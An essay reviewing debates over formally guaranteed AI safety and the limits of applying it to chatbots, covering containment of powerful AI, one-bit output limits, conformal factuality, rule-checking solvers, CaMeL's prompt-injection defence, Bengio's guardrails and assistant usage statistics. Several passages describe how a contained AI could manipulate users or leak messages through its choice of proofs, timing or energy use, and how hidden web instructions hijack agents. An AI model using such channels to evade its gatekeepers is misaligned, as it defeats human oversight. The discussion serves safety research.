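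Dickson also doubted that anyone could collect enough data about a person to start such a model running. Researchers at Google had recently spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would fill 1.4 million petabytes. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the GS AI paper who later wrote the ARIA programme's revised thesis, replied that a guarantee does not need complete data. Engineers can use a model to show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Her reply is correct, and it works well for temperatures because engineers know which quantity to limit and roughly where the limit should be, but they know neither for a person's beliefs.

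A formal guarantee can hold and still cover little of the risk. Dickson's example was the *Perseverance* rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's onboard software would not make it fail. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions, so even perfect verification of the code would not address the other 80%. People worry mostly about what an AI assistant tells them, so a proof that its servers run its code correctly would leave out an even larger share of their concerns.

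One of his objections applies to chatbots because people use them over the internet. A user who receives a proof that a chatbot is harmless can't tell whether it describes the system they are using. Ammann's answer was to combine the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This looks like a solvable engineering problem, and it isn't specific to conversation, since the owner of a grid controller would also want to know that the proof describes the machine in the control room.

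In the comments, one reader objected that Dickson had described GS AI as promising a zero failure rate, when its proponents would accept a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. Dickson replied that for the threats people care about most, such a bound would have to be extremely close to zero. If a DNA synthesiser had a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon each time somebody tried, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of success. Dickson asked for an example of a looser guarantee that would still be interesting.

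Even a loose bound would be useful in everyday conversation. A proof that at most 1% of an assistant's replies mislead the reader would be valuable, and far better than what people get from most sources of advice. But nobody has managed to define what counts as misleading. Dangerous applications need very tight bounds, though engineers can often define the events involved.

Another commenter complained that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the one in the papers, since a synthesiser that provably refuses certain pathogens does not require simulating the whole human body. Omohundro wrote that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew different conclusions, because people would soon face much more powerful adversaries and have AI systems that were much better at mathematics. Dickson's claims were mostly about the near term, so they support a forecast that guarantees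 will come late but do little to show that conversation lies permanently outside them.

### Hatfield-Dodds: what verified software leaves over

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintained Hypothesis, an open-source software-testing library used by about a million developers. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he liked formal verification and wanted it in the portfolio, but thought many papers claimed too much for it.

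He directed his argument about competitiveness at people who would have AI write verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He approved of the software, but did not believe that explicit programs would outperform machine learning at what it does best. He said people should use explicit programs where they do perform better, but that elsewhere "there will be a residual" whose risks somebody still has to deal with.

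Conversation surely belongs to that residual. Programmers spent decades writing dialogue systems by hand, and none came close to the range of a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro had hoped to extract conventional code from trained networks, but the demonstration Tegmark described was a program for adding numbers.

Hatfield-Dodds also called "tool AI" an unstable proposal, because as soon as a company releases a powerful tool, somebody will ask it what the best action is, have it express the answer as commands to a robot, and run this in a loop. Turning the tool into an agent, a system that carries out tasks in several steps, takes only a few lines of code.

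Omohundro answered the talk in a comment under Ammann's post. He agreed that nobody is likely to verify a large language model directly, and said this was why the proposals put a gatekeeper between the model and the world. He also claimed that a powerful AI system could solve any problem people want solved just as well if it accepted only formal specifications and returned solutions with proofs.

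That holds for problems that come with a specification or can easily be given one. Someone who asks whether to leave a job usually has no specification, and much of the help they want is in working out what would count as a good outcome. An AI system could help them write a specification, but it would have to do so in conversation, before a gatekeeper had anything to check.

Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro also disagreed about DNA synthesis, and Omohundro's answer has a close parallel in language. Hatfield-Dodds had said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed to work out which sequences are safe. They assumed a list of approved sequences, perhaps drawn up by a biosafety board, and the machine only had to refuse everything else. An approved list replaces a hard scientific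 question with a simple lookup, but it also blocks every safe sequence the board has not yet considered.

A company can do the same with language. If a bank's chatbot may send only replies that its lawyers have approved, a gatekeeper can enforce that rule perfectly. The solar-panel robots with their script would work the same way. Such a guarantee covers a use of language, but the restricted system is no longer a general-purpose assistant.

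### Ammann excludes chatbots

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) answered the main criticisms together. Ammann spoke for herself and not for all the co-authors. She claimed only that the approach deserved serious investment, not that it would certainly work or deal with every risk from AI.

In her account, GS AI works best in domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics do not dominate. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out according to the law of large numbers. A grid operator can forecast the electricity demand from millions of households switching their kettles on and off, but averaging doesn't help predict one person's reaction to one piece of advice. She also said that she did not consider GS AI "a promising approach for building safe chat bots", because natural language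 is such an open domain that formally specifying safety there seemed intractable to her.

This was a judgement about difficulty, with no argument that a specification is impossible. The law of large numbers also does apply to one version of the problem. If an assistant has many millions of users, its developer might predict quite accurately how many people per million will resign after a certain kind of reply. That could support a statistical limit on harm across the whole population, but it would not guarantee anything for any one user, and somebody would still have to decide which resignations were harmful.

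Ammann thought GS AI could be more than a niche method even with chatbots excluded. She named electricity grids, supply chains and research and development among the suitable uses, and argued that protecting critical infrastructure would reduce the danger from AI. Each application may be narrow, but a general procedure for producing them could have wide reach if people applied it in many places. An organisation can also reuse a world model and a specification when it moves to a better AI system, so the cost per system falls over time.

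This argument is about value and risk, and it is much weaker when applied to use. A grid operator knows beforehand that it needs a grid controller and can pay for a specification. A person talking to an assistant may ask about a spreadsheet and then a divorce within five minutes. The assistant could pass the spreadsheet to a verified tool, but the guarantee would cover only the tool's calculation, not what the assistant says about the result or the divorce.

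Some of the techniques Ammann recommends also help explain why conversation is hard. One of them avoids having to define safety as a whole. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to prove that over the next two steps or so the system will stay in a region from which the backup can still rescue it, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. If the next steps would take the system out of that region, the backup takes over.

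This design needs a backup controller that can undo the damage. Power stations can restore a grid's frequency, but once a user has read a persuasive falsehood, no backup controller can restore their earlier state of mind. A correction may help, but nobody can prove that it will. The effects may also take years to appear, so a guarantee that covers only the next few steps would not cover most of them.

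The systems Ammann described are more capable than those that could greatly help a malicious person cause large-scale harm, but not quite capable of discovering and exploiting new physics by computation alone. It may no longer be safe for people to interact with such a system directly, because it might be able to model and exploit their psychology. Under GS AI, people would keep such a system in a secure container and extract useful information from it, without trying to change its goals.

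Ammann's exclusion of chatbots and the earlier reply, apparently Dalrymple's, lead to much the same arrangement. Ordinary users would receive verified products of the strongest systems' work instead of chatting with those systems. Developers could keep offering weaker assistants with whatever safety methods they already used.

### At most one bit

Products can carry messages too, a problem the GFlowNet proposal tried to solve with training. Ammann proposed using proof. The contained AI system has to prove that its answer solves the problem without violating the safety specification, and that no other answer does. It can then only give that answer or decline. That choice carries at most one bit of information, so the system can influence the world by at most one bit each time somebody uses it.

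Suppose a user asks for the prime factors of 391 in ascending order. The only correct answer is 17 and 23, so an honest solver and a malicious one would have to write the same numbers. The user learns something, but the answer doesn't reflect anything the AI system might want. The malicious solver can't leave out a factor either, which addresses one of the critic's worries about omission.

If k different answers satisfy the specification, the system can choose any of them or decline, and the limit becomes:

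information ≤ log₂(k + 1) bits

With one acceptable answer, the choice carries one bit of information. With 1,023 acceptable schedules for a power station, it carries 10 bits, enough to encode a number between 0 and 1,023. Ammann suggests that where uniqueness is too hard to prove, people could instead limit the amount of information in the choice. They could often restore uniqueness by adding requirements, such as asking for the cheapest schedule and fixing a rule for breaking ties.

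The argument holds only if the gatekeeper does not show people the proof itself, since one answer can have many proofs and the system could hide a message in its choice among them. One commenter pointed out that the system could also send signals through how long it takes or how much energy it uses. Even a unique answer can be harmful, such as a recipe for a poison that the specification fails to exclude.

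Open-ended text is far outside the limit. Written English carries about one bit of information per character, because the next letter is usually predictable. A 300-word reply has about 1,800 characters, so it carries about 1,800 bits. That corresponds to 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible replies, a number with more than 540 digits.

Filtering hardly reduces this. A gatekeeper that passes only a fraction p of the possible replies removes about log₂(1/p) bits, so one that passed only one reply in a billion billion would remove about 60 of the 1,800 bits. These figures are rough, and they overstate the freedom in a reply to a particular question, because the question makes some words much more likely than others. But even a tenth of the total would leave the system 180 bits to choose with.

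Making an assistant deterministic, so that it always gives the same reply to the same question, would not help, because the specification itself has to allow only one reply. If it allows a vast number, an untrusted model still determines which one the user gets, even if the result is predictable.

The number of bits in an answer also does not measure how much is at stake. A one-word "yes" to "Should I leave my job?" may change the rest of someone's life. The one-bit limit restricts how elaborate a manipulation can be, which matters if the danger is a superintelligence that plants ideas in people's heads over a long conversation, but it does not protect anyone from a single bad answer. Ammann relies on the proof of correctness for that, and nobody can prove that "yes" is a correct answer to this question, let alone the only correct one.

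### The request for a fraction

Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the GS AI paper was drafted and had been offered co-authorship, but he replied under Ammann's post that GS AI advocacy still frustrated him. When advocates discuss whether the approach is feasible, he wrote, they describe it as suited to closed and well-understood domains, which exclude natural language. When they argue that it is important, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He conceded that the two arguments often came from different people.

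The complaint is fair to much of the early writing. The GS AI paper says in its abstract that safety is especially crucial for systems with a high degree of autonomy and general intelligence, but most of its worked examples are specific applications. Ammann's containment proposal connects general systems to specific applications by letting the contained AI be as general as anyone likes, provided that everything it sends out goes through a narrow, verified channel. This works only if the system's owners give up using it directly. Hatfield-Dodds's point about competitiveness applies here, because a rival can sell customers direct conversation with its best model and the careful company cannot.

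Hatfield-Dodds also called GS AI vaporware and asked for a demonstration project, which is a reasonable request to make of any engineering proposal. A defender answered that less than a year had passed since the paper came out and that ARIA and others were already funding projects that would serve as tests. A guarantee holds relative to a world model, and operators learn through monitoring when that model no longer fits, so Hatfield-Dodds was wrong to write that monitoring a running system would be pointless if people really had a guarantee.

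People sympathetic to the approach disagreed about what it was for. One commenter who worked on GS AI saw it as a source of several layers of protection, each with holes that other layers might cover, and thought "guaranteed safe" was a misnomer if this was the aim. Another participant did not think of it that way. The exclusion of chatbots matters more if the approach is meant to be sufficient by itself, because it then cannot leave conversation to other layers of protection.

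Another commenter, who had done part of a doctorate in program synthesis and broadly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds, questioned Ammann's statement that GS AI addresses systems able to exploit human psychology. The commenter strongly expected that GS AI would not handle such systems, unless the proposal was either not to build them or to use them only for tasks where people can prove that an answer is both correct and unique. The commenter wanted proponents to say so directly if they meant the first, and wanted an estimate of the fraction of economically valuable work covered if they meant the second. The commenter also asked how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

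Another reader tried to answer the question about psychology on Ammann's behalf, suggesting that the overapproximation might be that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits. If each use of the AI system conveys at most one bit, people could then use it up to N times. The reader noted that nobody knows a good value for N. A thousand hostile bits in one minute may also be more dangerous than the same number spread over a year, so different periods would need different limits. AI systems can also affect people's minds through the physical world, for example through drugs or disease, which would require separate guarantees. Even without these problems, the scheme would allow only a limited number of very short answers, which rules out conversation.

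Nobody in the discussion gave the fraction. Dalrymple had not derived his 5% target from a list of tasks, and his later estimate, which was a share of GDP, did not require each answer to be unique.

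## 2024 to 2026: the guarantees that language assistants can have

Ammann's claim that it is intractable to specify safety in natural language was about safety as a whole. Narrower properties of a conversation are easier to define, and from 2024 onwards researchers proved several of them for language models. Some of these guarantees hold for every possible prompt. They are exceptions to the claim that conversation lies outside formal guarantees.

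### Keeping an assistant on its subject

A health service may want its chatbot to discuss only health. Users can often defeat ordinary restrictions, for instance by adding meaningless characters to a request for help with tax fraud. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, proved a limit on off-topic answers that holds whatever the user types.

Their method, VALID, uses two language models. A large general model drafts a reply. A small guide model, which has seen only text on the permitted subject, then estimates how probable that reply is as a piece of on-topic writing. The system releases the draft only if the large model's probability for it is not too many times higher than the guide's. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. For a reply y of N tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the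 theorem is:

P(the system returns y, given any prompt) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × T × G(y)

G(y) is the guide's probability for the reply, and k is a strictness setting that the operator chooses. The bound holds because the system rejects y if the large model gives it a probability above 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). Otherwise, the chance of producing y in one attempt is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), and T attempts multiply that chance by at most T. A hostile prompt can't loosen the bound, because the guide never receives the prompt.

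Emde and colleagues tried this on medical questions, using a model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. At a setting that rejected 10% of legitimate medical answers, the bound for the median off-topic answer was about 10²⁴ times lower than the probability the unrestricted model gave it after an ordinary question. The restriction makes the model somewhat less useful. The large model correctly answered 73.4% of a standard set of medical research questions. With a bound of 10⁻⁵ on each off-topic answer in the test data, 66.7% of the questions had a correct answer that also passed the check, and with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ only 47.7% did.

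The theorem bounds the probability of one text at a time, and nobody can list all off-topic texts to add up their probabilities. Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹ for an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden reply a year, but that arithmetic covers only a single forbidden text. For a thousand forbidden texts, the bounds add up to 10⁻⁶, which would allow about 315 such replies a year. The true number could be far lower, but the certificate doesn't show that.

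The guide also captures very little of what text means. A tax chatbot may correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due, but the guide would also accept that answer if the user had asked how often to shower. Emde and colleagues expect that the guide often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. They conclude that VALID can block a model's responses but probably cannot align the model.

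VALID only works for an assistant with a set subject, and almost no text is off-topic for a general-purpose assistant. A developer could instead train the guide on everything except one dangerous subject, such as making pathogens, which would give even a general assistant a useful limit. But a guide trained on a lot of ordinary biology would probably assign text about making pathogens a higher probability than a narrowly trained guide would, so the bound would be looser.

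### Deleting claims that may be false

A chatbot can stay on topic and still make false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to limit the share of answers that contain any false claim. They used conformal prediction, a statistical technique that calculates a limit on future errors from past ones.

Suppose a developer has a model answer 99 questions and pays experts to mark every claim in the answers as true or false. A scoring program also gives each claim a confidence score. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims, then ranks the 99 cut-offs and adopts the 90th from the bottom. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below this value. A new answer has a lowest safe cut-off of its own, which is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the enlarged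 ranking. The adopted value is therefore high enough with a probability of at least 90%. For any chosen error rate α, the guarantee is:

P(the reference supports everything left in the answer) ≥ 1 − α

The reference can be an expert's answer or a body of text such as Wikipedia. When Mohri and Hashimoto applied the method to GPT-4, the share of short biographies without a false claim rose from 30% to 80%, and the share of correct solutions to mathematics problems rose from 75% to 95%. Most of the original claims remained after the deletions.

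The proof assumes that new questions are so similar to the old ones that nobody could tell from the data which came first. It also assumes a judge who decides whether the reference supports a claim. The 90% is an average over all questions. If one question in twenty is about medicines and only 40% of those answers are free of errors, a rate of 93% on the rest still satisfies the guarantee.

High confidence also requires a lot of labelled data. With n labelled questions, the theorem can't certify an error rate below 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing at most one false answer in a million would take about a million labelled questions. This seriously limits the theorem's use for rare but dangerous mistakes.

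By 2026 researchers had found that the main assumption is fragile. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer using reference documents. When they set the cut-off with claims written by GPT-4 and then filtered a different model's answers, accuracy could fall below the guaranteed level, most clearly in mathematics. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the labelled data restored the guarantee, but it made the cut-off so strict that many answers came out empty, and an empty answer counts as accurate because it contains nothing false.

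*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same trade-off for answers that draw on several searches in a row. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that gives more weight to past questions that resemble the new one, with a proof that coverage holds even when past and new questions differ. The paper tests the method on multiple-choice exam questions, where checking an answer is much simpler than in a conversation.

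A general-purpose assistant is exposed to this kind of shift because its users constantly bring new subjects and its developer keeps replacing the model. The method is also limited to statements that a reference could support, so it can test "The notice period is three months" but not "You should resign."

### Checking an answer against written rules

Some assistants have to follow existing written rules, such as a returns policy or the terms of an insurance plan. According to *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), the dominant approach is to put the rules in the prompt and let the model apply them. The alternative is to translate both the rules and the reply into logical formulas and check them with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Amazon sells such a service, called Automated Reasoning checks. *Stratified Consistency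 Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) describes how to train a small, inexpensive model to do the translation for customer-service chatbots.

Suppose a shop accepts returns of unopened items within 30 days, and a customer with an unopened item asks on day 20 whether they can send it back. The assistant drafts "Yes". The solver looks for any case in which the policy and the customer's facts hold but the reply is false:

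policy AND facts AND NOT reply

If there is no case in which the policy holds and the reply is false, the reply follows from the policy. This is a complete proof with no error rate, and the proof holds for every customer with the same facts.

The solver's proof covers only the formulas, which a language model usually wrote. A shop's 30-day return policy, for example, may not specify whether the period starts at purchase or delivery. If the model chose purchase and the shop meant delivery, the solver will prove that a customer who bought an item 33 days ago and received it 28 days ago has no right to return it. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), a system that turns written access rules into code, can produce different code from the same sentence on different runs, so it relies on tests and on people being able to inspect the intermediate steps.

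In *interwhen* (2026), a language model first writes a formal specification from the policy text. It then writes a checking program in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, together with a proof that the program matches the specification. The only unproved step is the one from the policy text to the specification. Nobody can prove that step, because the policy text has no formal meaning to compare the specification with.

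People can test the translation in special cases. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) describes a round-trip test for 587 access policies from Amazon's cloud. A model explains a policy in ordinary English, a fresh session rebuilds the policy from the explanation alone, and a program checks whether the two versions are equivalent. This works because the original policy was already formal. When a policy exists only in ordinary language, as a returns policy does, a person has to judge whether the formula captures it.

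A lawyer can review the translation of a policy once, before the assistant goes into service. Translating the replies is a bigger problem because it happens thousands of times a day without human review. If the model translates 99% of replies correctly, about one certificate in a hundred applies to a mistranslation of the reply. The method is still valuable where a company has firm rules, but its overall reliability is closer to the translator's than to the solver's.

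### Limiting what an agent can do

When an assistant can send emails or move money, engineers can place guarantees on those actions instead of its words. One danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or message that the assistant reads. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the user's request from such material. A planning model turns the request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it and labels each piece of data with its source. Before every tool call, the interpreter checks whether data from that source may be used in the call. If the interpreter and the labels are correct, hidden text can't cause a forbidden call.

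*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents, CaMeL is substantially more secure than several simpler defences and loses relatively little usefulness. CaMeL's guarantee has gaps in practice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL's plans use a subset of Python whose features make it hard to prove strong statements about where information flows.

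Someone must also decide which calls to forbid, and no fixed list works for a general agent. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of sending money, which is right if the user asked the agent to pay refunds but theft if the user asked for a summary of their inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each request. This fits the limits to the task, but the translation from English into a policy is again unproved. A web page full of false claims can also still distort a summary without the agent making any forbidden call.

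### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher and co-author of the GS AI paper, has tried to bound the probability of harm itself. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues start from many competing theories of how the world works, each of which gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, but the highest of these probabilities is an upper limit on the true one, as long as the true theory is among them.

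Listening to every pessimist would forbid everything, so the method drops theories that the evidence has made implausible. It ranks theories by their current probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The main result says that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every action at every moment:

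P(harm, under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept

The condition is that α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. The result doesn't require the data to come from a stable source, which makes it more robust than conformal prediction.

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if a payout is too high. They considered 1,024 theories of how the arms pay, all equally likely at first. The bound holds with 95% confidence only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, guardrails with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it died often.

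A theory of how people react to advice would start with a probability far below 1 in 1,024. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability, a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down starts at about 10⁻³⁰¹. The guardrail would then have to keep almost every theory that the evidence hasn't made extremely improbable, and some of those will predict disaster from ordinary advice. More data would remove them, but an assistant seldom gets data on what happened to its users.

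This leads to another difficulty, which Bengio and colleagues raise. As long as records of harm are accurate, a theory about whether harm occurred and a theory about whether someone recorded harm make the same predictions, so data can't distinguish them. If users who follow bad advice never report back, the records are wrong from the start.

In the slot machine example, harm was defined exactly, as a payout above a fixed number, but the theorem applies to any harm that either happens or doesn't. Bengio and colleagues suggest that people could describe harm in ordinary language and the system could consider several interpretations, each with a probability. In 2024 they listed how to do this as an open problem.

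### Scientist AI and harm in ordinary language

Bengio's later proposal, Scientist AI, addresses that problem. It appeared in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). In its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Bengio's nonprofit LawZero calls the result a formal safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use.

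The design centers on a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data distinguish facts from things people have said. "The Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward" is a fact about the society, but the predictor must work out separately whether the Earth does so. The aim is to explain what people say without imitating their goals. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

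A guardrail then asks the predictor how likely a harmful event H is if the system releases an answer, and how likely if it stays silent. If the odds of H rise by too much, the system withholds the answer. The theorem concerns the danger that the predictor itself is bad. It defines a dangerous predictor as one that, even behind the guardrail, raises the odds of H over a whole deployment by more than a set limit, and it states:

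P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R describes predictors before training. If we group them by how well they fit the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The algebra is short, but the two numbers are hard to estimate, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually makes healthy users ill. Suppose this took 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users, and 1% of predictors made any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.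 They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors in conversation are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that underestimates the damage done by flattery would probably do so on most of the 10,000 occasions.

The theorem also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, and that conclusion may be wrong. If the data contain too little about how flattery affects people, even a perfect predictor will miss the harm. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes like this, misuse, or hostile prompts.

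Bengio and colleagues let the designers state harm, H, as a sentence in ordinary language instead of a formula. If the sentence has several readings, the predictor should spread its probability over them. But the argument needs the predictor to understand the sentence as people mean it. Bengio and colleagues list this as an assumption, support it with informal arguments and propose experiments to check it. The predictor therefore does the translation that the rule-checkers leave to a separate model, and the translation is still unproved.

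The sentence must also be definitely true or false. "Red is the best color" doesn't qualify, and the system would store it as a report of somebody's taste. "The user goes to hospital within a month" qualifies, but "The advice was bad for the user" may not, for the same reason as in the career example. The designers therefore have to choose the event. Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult normative question and don't resolve it. They add that H need not be perfect, because it only guides the guardrail and the analysis, and the predictor is never trained to avoid it.

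Scientist AI makes the problem smaller, because writing "the user goes to hospital" is much easier than modelling a hospital, and a designer can add more such events with little extra work. If the assumption about language holds, this improves on specifications that need a formula for every term. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can also produce an agent with guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) is more cautious and treats the predictor as one component that still needs independent verification and operational controls.

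A case in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) supports that caution. An agent built on an ordinary model was about to file a dispute over a removed video. A guardrail returned a risk score of zero, and the agent treated this as confirmation that it had met all the conditions. That guardrail only gave advice, whereas the one in Scientist AI can block an answer, but a low estimate of one kind of harm is still easy to mistake for general approval.

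### Advice on stopping a medicine

Suppose a user writes that they have taken an antidepressant for two years, feel well and want to stop. The assistant drafts a sensible reply, saying that many people stop successfully, that stopping suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety, and that the user should see their doctor and reduce the dose slowly.

With VALID, a health service could certify that its chatbot is very unlikely to answer with any particular text about tax fraud. The draft would probably pass, but "Stop taking it today" might pass too, because it is also about medicine and uses much the same words.

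A conformal filter would split the draft into claims and delete the doubtful ones. This requires data in which each claim in an answer is labelled correct or incorrect, like the medical data in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). The filter would then guarantee that at least 90% of answers to similar questions contain no false claim. But deleting claims can make a reply more dangerous. If the sentence about dizziness scores just below the cut-off, the filter deletes it, and the user may read only the true claim that many people stop successfully.

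A rule-checker could use the leaflet that comes with the medicine. Suppose the leaflet includes a rule that anyone who has taken the drug for more than six weeks should reduce the dose gradually. Because the user mentioned taking it for two years, the solver could prove that the draft obeys this rule and that "Stop taking it today" breaks it. This is probably the most useful guarantee now available for this request. It depends on a correct translation and accurate facts from the user, and the rule may be wrong for someone who needs to stop at once because of a dangerous reaction.

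Limits on tool use do not guarantee anything about the draft, because it involves no action. They would matter if the assistant could also cancel the user's repeat prescription, since an interpreter could then guarantee that no text on a website triggers the cancellation. That guarantee would not cover what the user does with the pills already at home.

The guardrail in Scientist AI would need a specified event, such as "the user goes to hospital within three months". Suppose the predictor gives this a probability of 1.0% if the assistant stays silent and 1.2% if it sends the draft. The guardrail compares log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which rise by about 0.18, so a limit of 0.1 would block the reply. But silence may be worse, because a user who gets no answer might simply stop. Bengio and colleagues note that their framework assumes silence is the cautious option, and that other situations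 need separate analysis. In addition, their 2026 theorem concerns harm that requires many coordinated errors, whereas one wrong answer is enough to cause harm here.

The 2024 bound applies to a single reply. It would hold if the true theory of how the user reacts were among those the guardrail kept. But under some plausible theory, the user will read the first sentence, feel reassured and skip the rest, and the bound has to allow for that.

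Existing guarantees cover whether a text is on its subject, whether a reference supports it, whether it follows a rule and whether an action is permitted. They don't cover what happens to the reader, who can misread an accurate answer that follows a medicine's leaflet word for word and stop taking the medicine. Only the Bayesian proposals aim to cover this, and they assume that their account of the reader is good enough without proving it.

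## 2024 to 2026: what people use assistants for and how much of it could be verified

When a commenter asked in early 2025 what fraction of valuable work GS AI could cover, few figures existed on what people did with AI assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published large studies of how people use their assistants, ChatGPT and Claude. The studies' categories separate programming from advice, which is enough for a rough estimate of how much a verifier could check, though neither company set out to measure that.

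### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) followed ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The sample was about 1.1 million conversations from between May 2024 and June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. So that no person had to read the messages, a language model sorted them individually into 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The team compared the model's labels with human judgements on a public collection of chats.

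Practical guidance (28.3% of messages), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%) together made up nearly 80% of use. Practical guidance covers how-to advice, health and fitness, ideas, and tutoring, which alone made up 10.2% of all messages. Computer programming made up only 4.2%. OpenAI's broader "technical help" category, which also includes mathematics and data analysis, made up 5.1%.

OpenAI now updates these figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages sent from July 2024 to September 2026 on free and paid accounts that individuals manage themselves. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through the 24 spreadsheets behind the October 2026 release, which OpenAI built from a million messages a month.

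| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that seeking information accounts for about another fifth, roughly the same share as writing. Most of the rest is chat, role play, talk about personal matters, or messages the classifier could not place. The 4.6% that news reports sometimes call "coding help" also includes mathematics and data analysis, so the share for programming alone must be smaller.

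The two series aren't exactly comparable. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, explains that OpenAI raised its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated the earlier months. The gap between 5.1% in the 2025 study and 4.6% in September 2026 is therefore too small to mean much, but the change of sample can't account for the much larger fall from 13.5%.

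Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages on ChatGPT grew 3.4-fold in the year to June 2025, while other messages grew eightfold. The two kinds were about equal in number at the start, so the total grew nearly sixfold. Technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to about 5% over roughly the same period, so the number of technical requests still more than doubled. Their share fell because people who don't program joined and existing users found more personal things to ask. Some programmers probably also moved to coding agents, which the ChatGPT data exclude.

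### What Claude produces

Anthropic publishes a similar study, the Economic Index, which in mid-2026 began to label each conversation by its main output. That label is more useful here than a topic label, because someone who asks about a database may want a query that runs or an explanation of why theirs is slow, and a verifier can check much more about the query.

The labels cover chats with Claude and sessions in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17% of conversations), documents and reports (15%), and guidance (11%). Grouped more broadly, conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance made up about a third, and written deliverables such as documents and presentations another third. Code and technical work made up about a sixth, more than three times the share of technical help in ChatGPT.

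What Claude produces depends heavily on whether people are using it for personal reasons or for work. Personal conversations most often produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%), and only 6% produced a document. Documents and reports were the most common output of work conversations, at 20%, while explanations made up 9%. More than 80% of the conversations that ended in guidance were personal, while 82% of those that ended in a database query were for work.

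Smaller samples show how much the measured mix of uses depends on whose chats are included. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses the Australian part of WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Writing made up 33.2% of those conversations. Technical help made up 9.0%, about twice its share in OpenAI's own data, and practical guidance only 14.7%.

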